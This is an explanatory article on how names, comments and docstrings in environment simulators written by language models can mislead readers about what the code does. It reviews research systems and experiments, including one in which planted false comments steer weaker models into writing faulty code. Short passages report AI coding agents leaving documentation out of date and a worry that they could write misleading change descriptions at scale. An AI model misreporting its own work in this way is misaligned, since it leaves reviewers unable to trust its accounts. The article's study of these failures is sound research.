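# Misleading names and comments in environment code written by language models

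## Environment code and the words inside it

Environment code simulates an environment, such as a board game, a grid of rooms and doors, or a cart balancing a pole. Given a situation and a move, it returns the next situation, and often a reward and a signal that the episode is over. People have long written these simulators by hand. Since about 2024, researchers have also had language models write them from written rules, recorded observations or both, so that an agent can try out moves in the program before making them in the actual environment. A program written by a language model for this purpose is called a *code world model*.

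Such a program contains instructions for the computer and words for the reader. The words are its *identifiers* (the names chosen for variables, functions, arguments and constants), its comments, and its *docstrings* (the plain-language descriptions at the head of functions), which together make up its *surface text*. The surface text does not have to match the instructions, so a person or another language model that reads the words and skims the rest can come away with a false picture of how the simulated world behaves.

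### States, actions and planners

In Sokoban, a computer puzzle from 1982, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares, but cannot push a box into a wall or another box. A *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, giving the positions of the player, boxes, walls and targets. An *action* is one move, such as a step to the right. The *transition function* T: S × A → S takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, s′ = T(s, a). *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) represents each state as a set of objects, each with a name, a position and any other fields it needs, such as whether a door is open and whether it is locked. A separate reward function scores each step and indicates whether the player has reached the goal.

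A *planner* is a search procedure that tries out actions inside the world model and picks the best. It passes the current state and a candidate action to the transition function, repeats this from each new state, and adds up the rewards along the way. Monte Carlo tree search, a common choice, builds a tree of possible futures and runs most of its trials on the branches that have scored best so far. It can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state by simulating random actions from it. Comments have no effect on a planner of this kind, because it uses only the values that the functions return. If the transition function lets a box slide into a wall, the planner will treat that move as possible when it makes plans.

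### From rules and recordings to a program

Tang and colleagues built one of the early systems, WorldCoder, around the language model GPT-4. The agent first acts at random and records each step. Once it has at least ten records, GPT-4 receives seven of them, each with a short English note on what changed, and a code template to fill in. GPT-4 writes a transition function in Python and, in response to a separate prompt, a reward function. The system then tests the program on every record, sends GPT-4 the records that the program predicted incorrectly, and asks it to debug the code. GPT-4 can revise the same program in several ways, so the repairs branch. The system picks the next program to revise at random, favoring those that predict more of the records correctly. It stops when a program predicts all of them correctly or after fifty rounds, in which case it keeps the best program so far.

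WorldCoder's second condition, which Tang and colleagues call optimism under uncertainty, is that some sequence of actions in the model must lead to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has never found. The condition then favors, for example, a reward function that gives a reward for touching the key, because the planner can work toward that. A code world model can thus contain rules that no observation supports yet. In Sokoban, the agent had a usable program after its first 50 actions, using about 400,000 tokens (about $15), and then chose its moves without calling GPT-4. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, took more than a million steps to learn puzzles with two boxes.

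Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, arrived at the same idea independently. Their language model starts from a written description of the environment and a fixed set of recorded transitions. It produces a Python class whose function `step()` returns the predicted next state ŝ′, the reward r̂ and the end-of-episode signal d̂. They score a program on N recorded transitions by

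A = (1/N) Σ [ ⅓·1(ŝ′ = s′) + ⅓·1(r̂ = r) + ⅓·1(d̂ = d) ],

where 1(·) is one if the two values match and zero if they do not. A prediction with the wrong next state but the right reward and ending still earns two thirds of a point. Monte Carlo tree search comes in twice here. It plans the agent's moves in environments with a limited list of actions, and it also steers the writing. In the writing tree each node is a program, and from a node the system asks the language model to write on from a partial program, to improve a complete one in the light of a transition it got wrong, or to fix one that crashes. Dainese and colleagues tried this on 18 environments, with ten recorded episodes apiece for most of them.

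*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the later form of the method to two-player games, including card games in which each player sees only part of the state. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules in English and five recorded games, and has to fill in a fixed set of Python functions that apply an action, list the legal actions, and return the player to move, the rewards and what each player can observe. Software turns every recorded transition into a unit test and sends the error message of a failed test back to the model with the code. The loop ends when all tests pass or the model reaches its call limit. A planner then uses the code to run 1,000 simulations before each move. In nine of ten games, this player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The team had invented four of the ten games for the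 study. The method failed on gin rummy, which has many-stage scoring. After 500 calls, the program still failed roughly one test in five.

A code world model must pass a check, called its *acceptance test*, before use. *Transition accuracy* is the share of sampled transitions on which the program and the real environment agree. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) disputes that a high score on random play makes a model good enough to plan with. Transition accuracy also compares only outputs, so a program gets the same score whether its docstring is true, false or missing.

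### Why code, and who is supposed to read it

The older way to learn a world model is to train a neural network on observations, so what it learns is spread across numerical weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with WorldCoder, whose learned model is symbolic and needs no further calls to a large network once it exists. Dainese and colleagues found that their programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model to predict each next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe this as a change in the language model's role, from being the world model to writing it.

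Code is also easy to change. When a new level introduces keys and doors, someone can add the missing rule to the old program and keep the rest. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Tang and colleagues count this among the system's strengths, since the agent transfers its knowledge to new environments by editing its code.

Another argument for code is that people can read it. Tang and colleagues argue that people can inspect what the system knows because high-level programming languages are made for people to read. Dainese and colleagues call code "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable". A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), contrasts verifiable simulation in code with "opaque latent states", and Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, say that the work from WorldCoder to Lehrach and colleagues makes the rules of a world "inspectable,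 testable, and revisable". (Chen and colleagues use the term "code world model" for something else, a coding agent that keeps track of a world while a video model draws it.) The repair loops described above support "testable" and "revisable", but "inspectable" has been tested less. Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban program human-understandable and print it for the reader to judge, which is reasonable but doesn't measure what readers understand from it.

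In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for quantitative guarantees, ideally proofs, that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model, so they want people to be able to audit the model, or at least its relevant parts. They rank ways of building the model by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, while Level 3 requires causal models "fully audited by human domain experts". In their view, a probabilistic program written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They add that such programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language model learned from code by human programmers. But code in a human style also has human-style names and comments, and an auditor will rely on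 them to some degree.

### What happens when the words change

Consistently replacing every identifier in a finished program with a meaningless one and deleting the comments and docstrings usually leaves the output unchanged. Python discards comments before it runs the program, keeps docstrings but doesn't use them unless the program accesses them, and treats names as labels for looking up values. Researchers make the same changes to test how much a reader depended on the words. There are exceptions, and they are unusually common in code world models.

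Some words in environment code are part of an interface. The tic-tac-toe program that Lehrach and colleagues print stores the position in a dictionary with the keys `board` and `current_player_mark`. The unit tests supply and expect states with those keys, so a program that used `grid` instead of `board` would fail even if it implemented the rules correctly.

In some programs, changing a name changes what the code does. In WorldCoder's template, each object takes its `name` field from the name of its class, and the transition function finds the boxes by searching for objects named "Box". If the class is renamed but the string is not, the search finds nothing, and a Sokoban program built this way would let the player walk onto the boxes.

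The words in environment code also matter when the code goes back into a language model's prompt. A comment doesn't change what the code computes, but it can influence what the model writes next. Dainese and colleagues include the full program from the previous attempt in their "improve" prompt. Lehrach and colleagues include the old code in each repair prompt and, once the game program is finished, paste it into another prompt that asks for a function to evaluate positions.

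### A box inside a wall

The following function is a constructed example that no language model wrote. It simulates a Sokoban-like corridor, a single row of numbered cells with one agent, one box and one wall. The argument `d` is the direction of the step, 1 for right and −1 for left.

```python
def push(agent, box, wall, d):
    """A box in the way moves ahead unless a wall blocks it."""
    target = agent + d
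    blocked = (target == wall)
    if blocked:
        return agent, box
    if box == target:
        box = box + d
    return target, box
```

Put the agent at 2, the box at 3 and the wall at 4, and step right. The target cell is 3. The wall is at 4, so `blocked` is false. The agent moves to 3, the box moves on to 4, and the function returns a box inside a wall. The condition compares the wall with the cell the agent is about to enter, whereas the docstring concerns the cell the box is about to enter. Every other kind of move comes out right:

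| Move | agent, box, wall, d | Docstring and game rules | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into a free cell | 2, 6, 9, 1 | agent 3, box 6 | agent 3, box 6 |
| Step into the wall | 2, 6, 3, 1 | agent 2, box 6 | agent 2, box 6 |
| Push the box into a free cell | 2, 3, 9, 1 | agent 3, box 4 | agent 3, box 4 |
| Push the box into the wall | 2, 3, 4, 1 | agent 2, box 3 | agent 3, box 4 |

In the Sokoban program that GPT-4 wrote for Tang and colleagues, one comment correctly labels a check for a wall or another box at the pushed box's destination. The next line of code looks up that cell.

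Surface text is *misleading* when it would lead a competent reader to predict behavior that the code does not have. A competent reader here is someone who knows Python, takes words in their ordinary sense, and has not traced the particular case by hand. Such a reader of `push` would predict that nothing moves in the last row of the table. The name `blocked` contributes to this mistake, although it is accurate on its own, since the variable records whether a wall blocks the agent.

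A program can be misleading without being a wrong model of its environment, and it can be a wrong model without being misleading. The docstring of `push` states the correct rule of the game, but it misleads because the code does not follow that rule. If the docstring instead said "A box in the way always moves ahead, even into a wall", it would match the code and mislead nobody, but the function would still be a bad simulation of Sokoban.

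*Uninformative* text suggests no answer. If `push(agent, box, wall, d)` becomes `f(a, b, c, d)`, with `e` for `target`, `g` for `blocked` and no docstring, it still returns 3 and 4 in the faulty case, but a reader who wants an answer has to work through the lines. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned colleagues against naming symbols after what they hoped for. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still believe that it implemented some part of understanding.

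*Outdated* text once fitted the code but no longer does. The docstring of `push` is misleading but not outdated, because in this example it never fitted the code. It would be both if an earlier version of `push` had checked the cell beyond the box and someone had later simplified the condition without updating the docstring. An outdated comment can also be harmless, for instance if it names the author of a helper function that somebody else has since rewritten.

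Text is *deceptive* only if its writer intends to mislead. A programmer might write this docstring to hide the fault from a reviewer, or might write it in good faith and then get the condition wrong. The function would be identical in both cases, and the reader would make the same mistake. Distinguishing them would require evidence about the writer, which the program does not contain.

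## Where the names and comments come from

In a code world model, a function's docstring may be older than the function, and the language model may not have written it. The words in such a program come from the prompt, the model's training data, comments the model writes before the code, and earlier versions of the program, roughly in that order.

### Words from the prompt

Lehrach and colleagues' prompt gave Gemini the name, the arguments and a one-line docstring for each function it had to fill in. The docstring of `apply_action` is "Returns the new state after an action has been taken", and that of `get_legal_actions` is "Returns legal actions that can be taken in current state." The researchers wrote these docstrings before any code existed and reused them from game to game.

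When such a docstring appears in the finished program, it specifies what the function should return. A gin rummy program that wrongly lists a discard as legal has the same docstring in `get_legal_actions` as a correct program, so a reader would be mistaken to treat it as Gemini's description of its own code.

The function names, like the dictionary keys in the tic-tac-toe program, are part of the interface, and they follow the format of OpenSpiel, a software library of games. A fixed name can describe only part of what its function does. For example, `get_current_player` returns −1 when the next event is random, such as a dice roll, and −4 when the game has ended, so it also checks whether the game is over. The docstring mentions both codes, but a reader who sees only the name later in the program will probably miss them.

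Some names come from the rules of the game. The rules of gin rummy use words such as "meld" and "knock", so a program based on them will likely have helper functions named after those terms. A card player who sees `is_meld` expects it to apply the whole rule and accept three or more cards of one rank, or a run in one suit, whether or not the code checks the suit.

The same prompt includes the instruction "Do write comments explaining what the code does", along with requests for compact code and helper functions. The heavy commenting in these programs is therefore partly a result of the researchers' prompt.

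### Words from memory

Some tasks come without a rule text. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of color numbers and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects. Before it can write a transition function, it has to decide which patches of color are objects and which of their properties belong to the state. It also has to name them. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of an agent on these games. Only one started with a fixed interface and code templates, so in the other versions that wrote simulators, the model chose even the function names.

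A model gets its vocabulary from its training data, which covers many well-known games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded plays by the two models, along with the reasoning behind each move. Staff at ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, wrote down a strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Both models repeatedly interpreted unfamiliar games as known ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout and Pong. In the game ls20, the player has to change a key until it matches the pattern on a goal, but GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In cd82, where the player turns a bucket and dips it to reproduce a painted target, GPT-5.5 reasoned about falling sand and the color-filling puzzle Flood-It.

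A program based on the Breakout theory would presumably have contained a `paddle` and a `ball`, with code to make the ball bounce. Those names would fit the code, since both would follow from the same mistake. The names would become misleading if later observations forced a change in the code but the names stayed the same.

A model can also keep a wrong account of a game because it won a level while relying on it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleports the active character. On the second level, which requires pushing and matching shapes, the theory became "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered.

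This evidence concerns reasoning in words, because the models were choosing moves and did not have to write a simulator. ARC Prize does not say how many of the 160 plays contained a borrowed game. GPT-5.5's reasoning comes from separate runs in a mode meant to draw out more explicit descriptions, which may have encouraged comparisons.

The two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark's semi-private games, and newer models have scored much higher. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 once the software around it retained the model's earlier reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which keeps notes in its own shorthand, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning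 between requests. Stronger models evidently get past a wrong first guess, but the scores don't show whether their programs still contain words from that guess.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one such wrong guess and its correction. The study followed a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as it played ls20. One floor tile in this game, marked with a white plus, turns the key to the next of four orientations. On its twelfth call, the model noticed the flash that signals that the key matches the goal, but it thought the plus had been collected, like a coin. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened whether the plus had been collected or had turned the key, so this success could not show which explanation was right. On its 21st call, the model corrected itself: "the plus was NEVER collected".

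The name `collected` implies that nothing more will happen if the player visits again. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another agent for the same benchmark, uses the names player, key, rotator and door in a worked example based on ls20. A reader who sees `rotator` expects a second visit to turn the key again. In a human play that Aioanei and colleagues reconstructed, the player stepped back onto the plus, which undid the match.

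A model can give an object a fitting name and still not act on it. At the start of level 3, the model named the new color-changing tile in all four of the published plays that Aioanei and colleagues re-ran, once as a "color wheel". In three of the four, it still walked to the goal with the wrong color first and lost a life. The model also wrote Python as it played. Aioanei and colleagues read forty stretches of play, each on a level that another play had completed, and found an incorrect measurement, search or simulator in thirteen. This count of faulty code does not cover faulty names.

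### Comments written before the code

A language model writes from beginning to end, and each new word depends on those before it. In Python, a function's name and docstring come before its body, so a model that writes a function in one go names and describes it before writing the code inside. That code then depends on the name and docstring, which can serve as a plan.

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how much such plans matter. Their tasks were programming problems, not environments. Most came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming exercises with tests, and they scored models by the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

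Researchers first looked at the commenting habits of 88 models. Comments made up 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of the output of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the two models solved 81.0% and 81.5% of the problems. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80%, comments made up less than 2% of the output for four and more than 30% for five. Within a single model, commenting looked much the same on solved and failed problems. The correlation between the kind of comment and success was at most 0.32 for any model, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the amount of commenting and success reached 0.53 in one case, but was 0.20 or lower for 78% of the models.

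In a subset of 13 models, the stronger ones used comments somewhat more often to explain their choices, instead of only describing the steps, but the trend was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two models that each solved about 60% of the problems devoted 18.1% and 40.7% of their comment lines to such explanations.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether comments influence the code. They had a stronger model solve each problem, starting its answer with a block of comments about its method. They placed only that block at the start of a weaker model's answer and let the weaker model continue. They tested twelve pairs, using three strong and four weak models. When the strong model's own solution had passed the tests, its comments raised the weaker model's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

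In one condition, a language model altered the comments by changing a single step or the name of the algorithm, so that they described a method that would fail. It kept the length and the confident tone, and changed about 2.3 of ten lines. Other conditions shuffled the comment lines or used comments about a different problem. The results below are for comments by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on problems it had solved itself.

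| Weaker model | No planted comment | Correct comment | One step corrupted | Lines shuffled | Comment on another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% | 67.4% | 19.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 26.3% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% | 45.4% | 8.5% |

One wrong step in a planted comment removed most or all of the benefit, and Qwen3-8B did worse than with no planted comment. Shuffling the lines did less harm, keeping 68% of the gain across all twelve pairs, which suggests that the weaker models used the lines more as separate hints than as a step-by-step argument. Comments about another problem lowered scores by 20.8 points on average, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length, so the weaker models apparently followed the comments even when they had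 nothing to do with the task.

Pan and colleagues give an example of a planted comment. The task is to count the possible original texts when a typist may have held one key down too long. Without the comment, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of repeated letters. The planted comment gave the formula as the sum of the extra letters in each run, plus one for the text as it stands. Qwen3-8B then wrote that formula and passed.

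The amount and style of the comments are thus a poor sign that the code is correct, and so is their tone. When Pan and colleagues rewrote correct comments with "maybe" and "I think" throughout, the two weaker models they tested did about as well as before. The models' performance depended on whether the comment described a method that works, which a reader can judge only by understanding the problem.

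The corrupted comments described methods that fail, so whenever the weaker model passed the tests anyway, its code must have departed from the comment above it. Pan and colleagues counted passes and did not compare the comments with the code, but by this reasoning between 28.4% and 74.2% of the programs in that column were correct but had a false comment. This assumes that the corruption always worked and that the tests would have exposed the failing method. Pan and colleagues checked 50 of the altered comments by hand. Where the weaker model failed because it followed the false step, the comment and code would agree and both be wrong, so a reader would not find the error by comparing them.

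Comments written by others are an imperfect stand-in here for those a model writes for itself. Pan and colleagues tested nine commenting instructions on 14 models, such as to comment densely, explain every choice, or leave comments out. Among the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B reliably gained from any of them, and its gain of 4.4 points was about a quarter of what it got from a stronger model's correct comments. An instruction can get a model to write more comments, but it doesn't make the plan in them correct. Gemma-4-E4B-IT scored 14.5 points lower when told to leave comments out, while many other models did about as well without them. For models like Gemma, comments seem to be working notes on what the model was about to do, which may not match what it then did.

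Pan and colleagues also had a category for comments that are wrong about the code next to them. The language model that sorted the comments put at most 0.7% of any model's comment lines in this category. The sample of 100 snippets labeled by hand contained only two such cases, which is too few to check the sorting, so the 0.7% figure is not usable as an error rate.

Comments probably influence environment code in the same way, since the mechanism does not depend on the kind of program. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller repeat of the experiment, in which models wrote classes for existing Java and C# projects. Its size may well differ for environment code, because a code world model usually goes through several rounds of repair after the first draft.

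### Words left over after a repair

A repair round starts from the old program, including its names and comments. Suppose a model wrote the rule for the plus in ls20 while it still treated the plus as an item to collect. The lines below are another constructed example, in which the variable `plus_collected` starts at 0 and one turn of the key produces a match.

```python
# stepping on the plus collects it and opens the goal
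if tile == "plus":
    plus_collected = 1
goal_open = (plus_collected == 1)
```

This agrees with every recording in which the player visits the plus once. Then a player steps on it twice, the goal closes again, and the program fails a test. Changing one line is enough to fix it:

```python
# stepping on the plus collects it and opens the goal
if tile == "plus":
    plus_collected = (plus_collected + 1) % 4
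goal_open = (plus_collected == 1)
```

After the first visit, the value is 1 and the goal is open. After the second, the value is 2 and the goal is closed, as in the game. The variable now counts turns of the key, from 0 to 3, but its name and the comment still describe the old theory, so a reader who trusts them will expect the goal to stay open.

Larger rewrites create more chances for comments to go out of date, because removing a rule or merging it with another can leave comments elsewhere that still refer to it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presents an agent that tests its program against recorded transitions and then refactors it, restructuring the code toward simpler abstractions. In some versions, Rodionov scheduled the refactoring and prompted the agent to replace special cases with shared rules. The prompts raised the score in three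 of four settings, but Rodionov notes that repeated refactoring can destabilize a model that is already partly correct. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 5 recorded 742 concepts about 25 games, where a concept is a named or unnamed piece of executable knowledge. While revising its models, the agent withdrew 143 of them, almost one in five. Neither paper counts how often such changes leave comments out of date.

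People have the same trouble. Ge, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMCup*, observe that programmers have more reason to update code than comments, and give an example from the JetBrains/android repository. A method that had returned a collection of names was changed to return true or false, but its comment still referred to a list of names. The programmer's updated comment removed the reference to the list but did not describe the new return value. Two older programs for updating comments kept the reference. GPT-4o, in Ge and colleagues' system, wrote that the method returns true if successful. On average, human raters preferred the system's updated comments to programmers' own.

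A language model can therefore update comments when that is its task. In their repair prompt, Lehrach and colleagues instead ask the model for code that passes the tests. They also ask for explanatory comments, but they don't ask the model to check the old ones.

Most measurements of what AI edits leave behind come from ordinary software. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) by five coding agents. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, since refactoring that preserves behavior may need no new documentation. But only 24% of the files an agent changed without documentation got a documented change within 90 days,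 compared with 48% of files changed with documentation.

These numbers are at best a rough guide to comments. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn looked at separate files, such as a project's README. Their method does not cover comments or docstrings inside the code, so an agent that carefully rewrote every docstring would still count as not having updated the documentation. The study also has no comparable figure for people, and its data end in August 2025, before the current generation of agents.

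*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favorable to agents. It compares pull request descriptions with the edits and finds that agents' descriptions match slightly better than people's. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the worry that agents write such descriptions without human oversight and could produce misleading ones at scale. Agents write a new description for each change, but they can more easily miss an old comment three functions away from the edit.

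Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* that wrong but plausible names can also survive when a model rewrites code, even beside correct comments.

Outdated text can also influence new code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes this for instruction files, in which a team tells its coding agents about a project's conventions. For example, a project's code counted money in whole cents, but its outdated file still called for floating-point amounts, and the agents followed the file. An outdated comment probably has less influence because it isn't an instruction. The proposed remedy is to tell the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation. That could backfire in a repair loop for a code world model, where the code has just failed a test and the comment may contain the correct rule,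 as the docstring of `push` does.

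## How words and behavior come apart in learned dynamics

When a language model writes physics code from recordings, researchers usually know the correct law, so they can tell exactly where a program departs from it. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) probed 72 such programs produced by earlier methods, along with programs from their own system. They report how the programs behaved and, for many of the failures, what the code got wrong. In a few cases they compare a program's label with what its code does, but they did not check names and comments systematically or test what readers understood from the programs. We can therefore only infer that a given label would mislead a reader, and the inference is firmer where the paper also gives the label.

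### Four tasks and 72 programs

The tasks are simulated control problems. In Two-room, a point must pass through a door in an inner wall. In Reacher, a flat arm with two links joined at an elbow must reach a target with its fingertip. In Cube, a gripper must pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. In PushT, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a set position and angle.

Bai and Xiong reimplemented six earlier methods with a shared interface, including WorldCoder and the tree search of Dainese and colleagues. They ran each method once per task with three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Some of the reimplementations had smaller budgets than the originals, and none could explore the environment on its own, so their failure counts don't apply to the original systems.

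The VisualPatchWorld system asks the language model for six programs in a single call. Each program opens with comments headed HYPOTHESIS and MECHANISM, and has up to twelve named constants with starting values. A numerical optimizer then fits the constants to the recordings, and the system keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on recordings held back from the fit. The language model therefore names each constant before its value is fitted, and the optimizer doesn't use the name when it changes the value.

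A planner then uses the chosen program to pick actions in the true environment. The table shows the percentage of episodes the planner solved. The figures for VisualPatchWorld are averages over three runs with Qwen3.5. "Revised" means the model had four more rounds to improve the program, using contact code it had tested and measurements from the recordings.

| Task | Program that changes nothing | Best of 18 earlier programs | VisualPatchWorld, first program | VisualPatchWorld, revised | True simulator |
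|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room | 5.2 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 16.4 | 49.6 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Cube | 69.2 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| PushT | 0.0 | 23.2 | 12.8 | 92.3 | 96.8 |

The program that returns the old state for every action does well on Cube because the planner's first candidate there is always a move toward the goal. The planner carries out that move when the model's predictions don't favor another.

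### An action that makes no difference

The shared interface requires every program to accept an action, even if the code doesn't use it. A reader who sees the argument will assume that the predicted state depends on it. Bai and Xiong tested whether it does by reversing the action or setting it to zero on 300 stretches of held-out recordings and checking whether the first predicted step changed. For 16 of the 72 programs, that prediction stayed the same more than 95% of the time.

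Another six programs did not load and five raised errors on every stretch, which brings the number that could not rank actions to 27. The 16 that ran normally could mislead a reader, whereas the failures of the other 11 would soon be obvious. Ten of the 16 came from Qwen3-Coder, five from gpt-oss-120b and one from Qwen3.5, so the problem depends heavily on which model writes the code.

When a program ignores the action, the planner gets the same prediction for every action it tries. It solves no more episodes than with the program that changes nothing: 5.2% on Two-room, 16.4% on Reacher and none on PushT. On Cube it solves 69.2%, a score that could be mistaken for that of a working model. Eight of the earlier programs for Cube led to exactly the same episodes as the program that changes nothing. Three of those eight did respond to the action, but not in a way that changed the planner's choice.

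### A point in place of an arm

Reacher's state contains the angles of the two joints and the position of the fingertip. If the links have lengths L₁ and L₂, the shoulder angle is θ₁ and the elbow angle is θ₂, the fingertip is at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Engineers call this calculation forward kinematics. Both links are 0.12 m long. When the arm points straight to the right, turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip about 2.4 cm upward. When the arm points straight up, the same turn moves it about 2.4 cm to the left.

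Six methods and three models produced 18 earlier programs for Reacher, of which 17 loaded. None of the 17 used a sine or cosine. They updated the fingertip's coordinates directly, as if it were a free point, for example by adding a multiple of the action to x. In such a model, an action pushes the fingertip the same way wherever the arm is. The 17 programs solved between 12.8% and 49.6% of the episodes. Six with this update did worse than the program that changes nothing.

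A line of code that adds a multiple of the action to x is clear on its own, and a reader who knows arms will notice that the cosines are missing. A misleading label can make that reader assume the code handles them. When gpt-oss-120b proposed programs for VisualPatchWorld, it called one a "two-link arm", but the code used the two joint angles as the coordinates of a base. A reader who trusted the label would expect the fingertip to swing in an arc. The best program from that call solved 49.2% of the episodes. When the prompt also contained 24 general laws of mechanics that gpt-oss-120b had written beforehand, including one for jointed arms, the best program solved 86.0%. The model could therefore write a law for jointed arms, but it still labeled a program without that law as an arm.

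If a formula lacks a cosine it needs, fitting its constants cannot add one. In one call, Qwen3.5 proposed both a correct arm and several free-point versions. The optimizer shrank the best free-point version's response to the action almost to zero, so the predicted fingertip stayed where it was. The same action moves the real fingertip in different directions from different positions, so predicting almost no movement fits better than predicting movement in one fixed direction. Anyone who read the formula without the fitted constant would still think the action moved the fingertip.

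None of the 48 programs proposed for Two-room modeled the wall. Bai and Xiong tested this by placing the agent next to the wall, well away from the door, and pushing it into the wall for five steps. In 43 of the programs, the agent passed through every time. Two of the 48 had labels that referred to obstacles, but they treated the door's coordinates as a barrier and blocked movement near the door, which is the only place where the agent can cross. The programs that VisualPatchWorld selected still solved about 94% of the episodes, so the missing wall cannot be detected from the planning score.

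### Constants that make up for other errors

During revision, programs for Cube could call a grasping function with a constant for the distance at which the gripper can hold the block. The recordings did not include how wide the gripper was open, so the optimizer had little data for fitting this grasp radius. It set the radius to 0.40 m, about fifteen times the distance the gripper typically moves in a step. A reader would assume that a grasp radius describes the gripper. Success on Cube fell from 81.5% to 78.9%, but Bai and Xiong had added functions for walls and jointed arms at the same time, so the radius may not account for the whole drop.

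In one series of PushT runs, the programs had the wrong rule for how the pusher follows its commands, and the fitted contact constants compensated for the error. The friction constant went from 0.9 to −0.13, although real friction cannot be negative. The block's mass shrank to 0.0003, and push strength rose from 0.5 to 12.3 or changed sign. These programs still solved 80.0% of the episodes on average. When Bai and Xiong supplied the correct pusher rule and left the contact rules alone, success fell to 52.0%.

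The names "friction" and "mass" were therefore wrong in programs that planned fairly well, and correcting only one value would probably have made the program worse. The values are at least visible in the code, so any reader who knows some physics will notice a negative friction, whereas an action that has no effect may look normal.

In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) learned a graph of which quantities in a simulated coffee shop depend on which others. The graph fitted the data well but included a spurious link between the coffee and milk inventories. Because the nodes have everyday names, a reader could easily think of a reason for the link and accept it.

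### A block that turns about the wrong point

A program for PushT has to compute whether the pusher touches the block and how far the block slides and turns. Bai and Xiong had Qwen3.5 write this part as a separate function, called a contact solver, before it saw the task. The solver takes the pusher and a description of the block, including its shape, mass and center of mass. Without any tests to pass, Qwen3.5 wrote solvers that replaced the block's outline with a circle. It wrote better solvers when they had to pass seven tests on made-up scenes. One test required that the pusher never end up inside the block, and another that an off-center push turn the block in the right direction.

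The solvers that passed all seven tests still had two faults. They rotated the block about the origin of its coordinate system instead of its center of mass, even though the center of mass was among their inputs. They also skipped the push whenever the pusher's center lay inside the block's outline. This happens often because the system enlarges the block by the pusher's radius and treats the pusher as a point, so contact appears as a point inside the outline.

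The first fault is large for a T. In the system's measurements, the bar is 120 by 30 pixels and the stem is 30 by 90, with the origin on the bar's outer edge. If the material is uniform, the center of mass is about 41 pixels from the origin, which is more than the bar's 30-pixel thickness.

Bai and Xiong found the faults when planning went badly, and added a test for each. The planner solved 53.1% of the episodes with a solver that passed seven of the nine tests, and 83.1% with one that passed all nine. A correct rule for the pusher's motion raised this to 92.3%. A program written by hand reached 96.4%.

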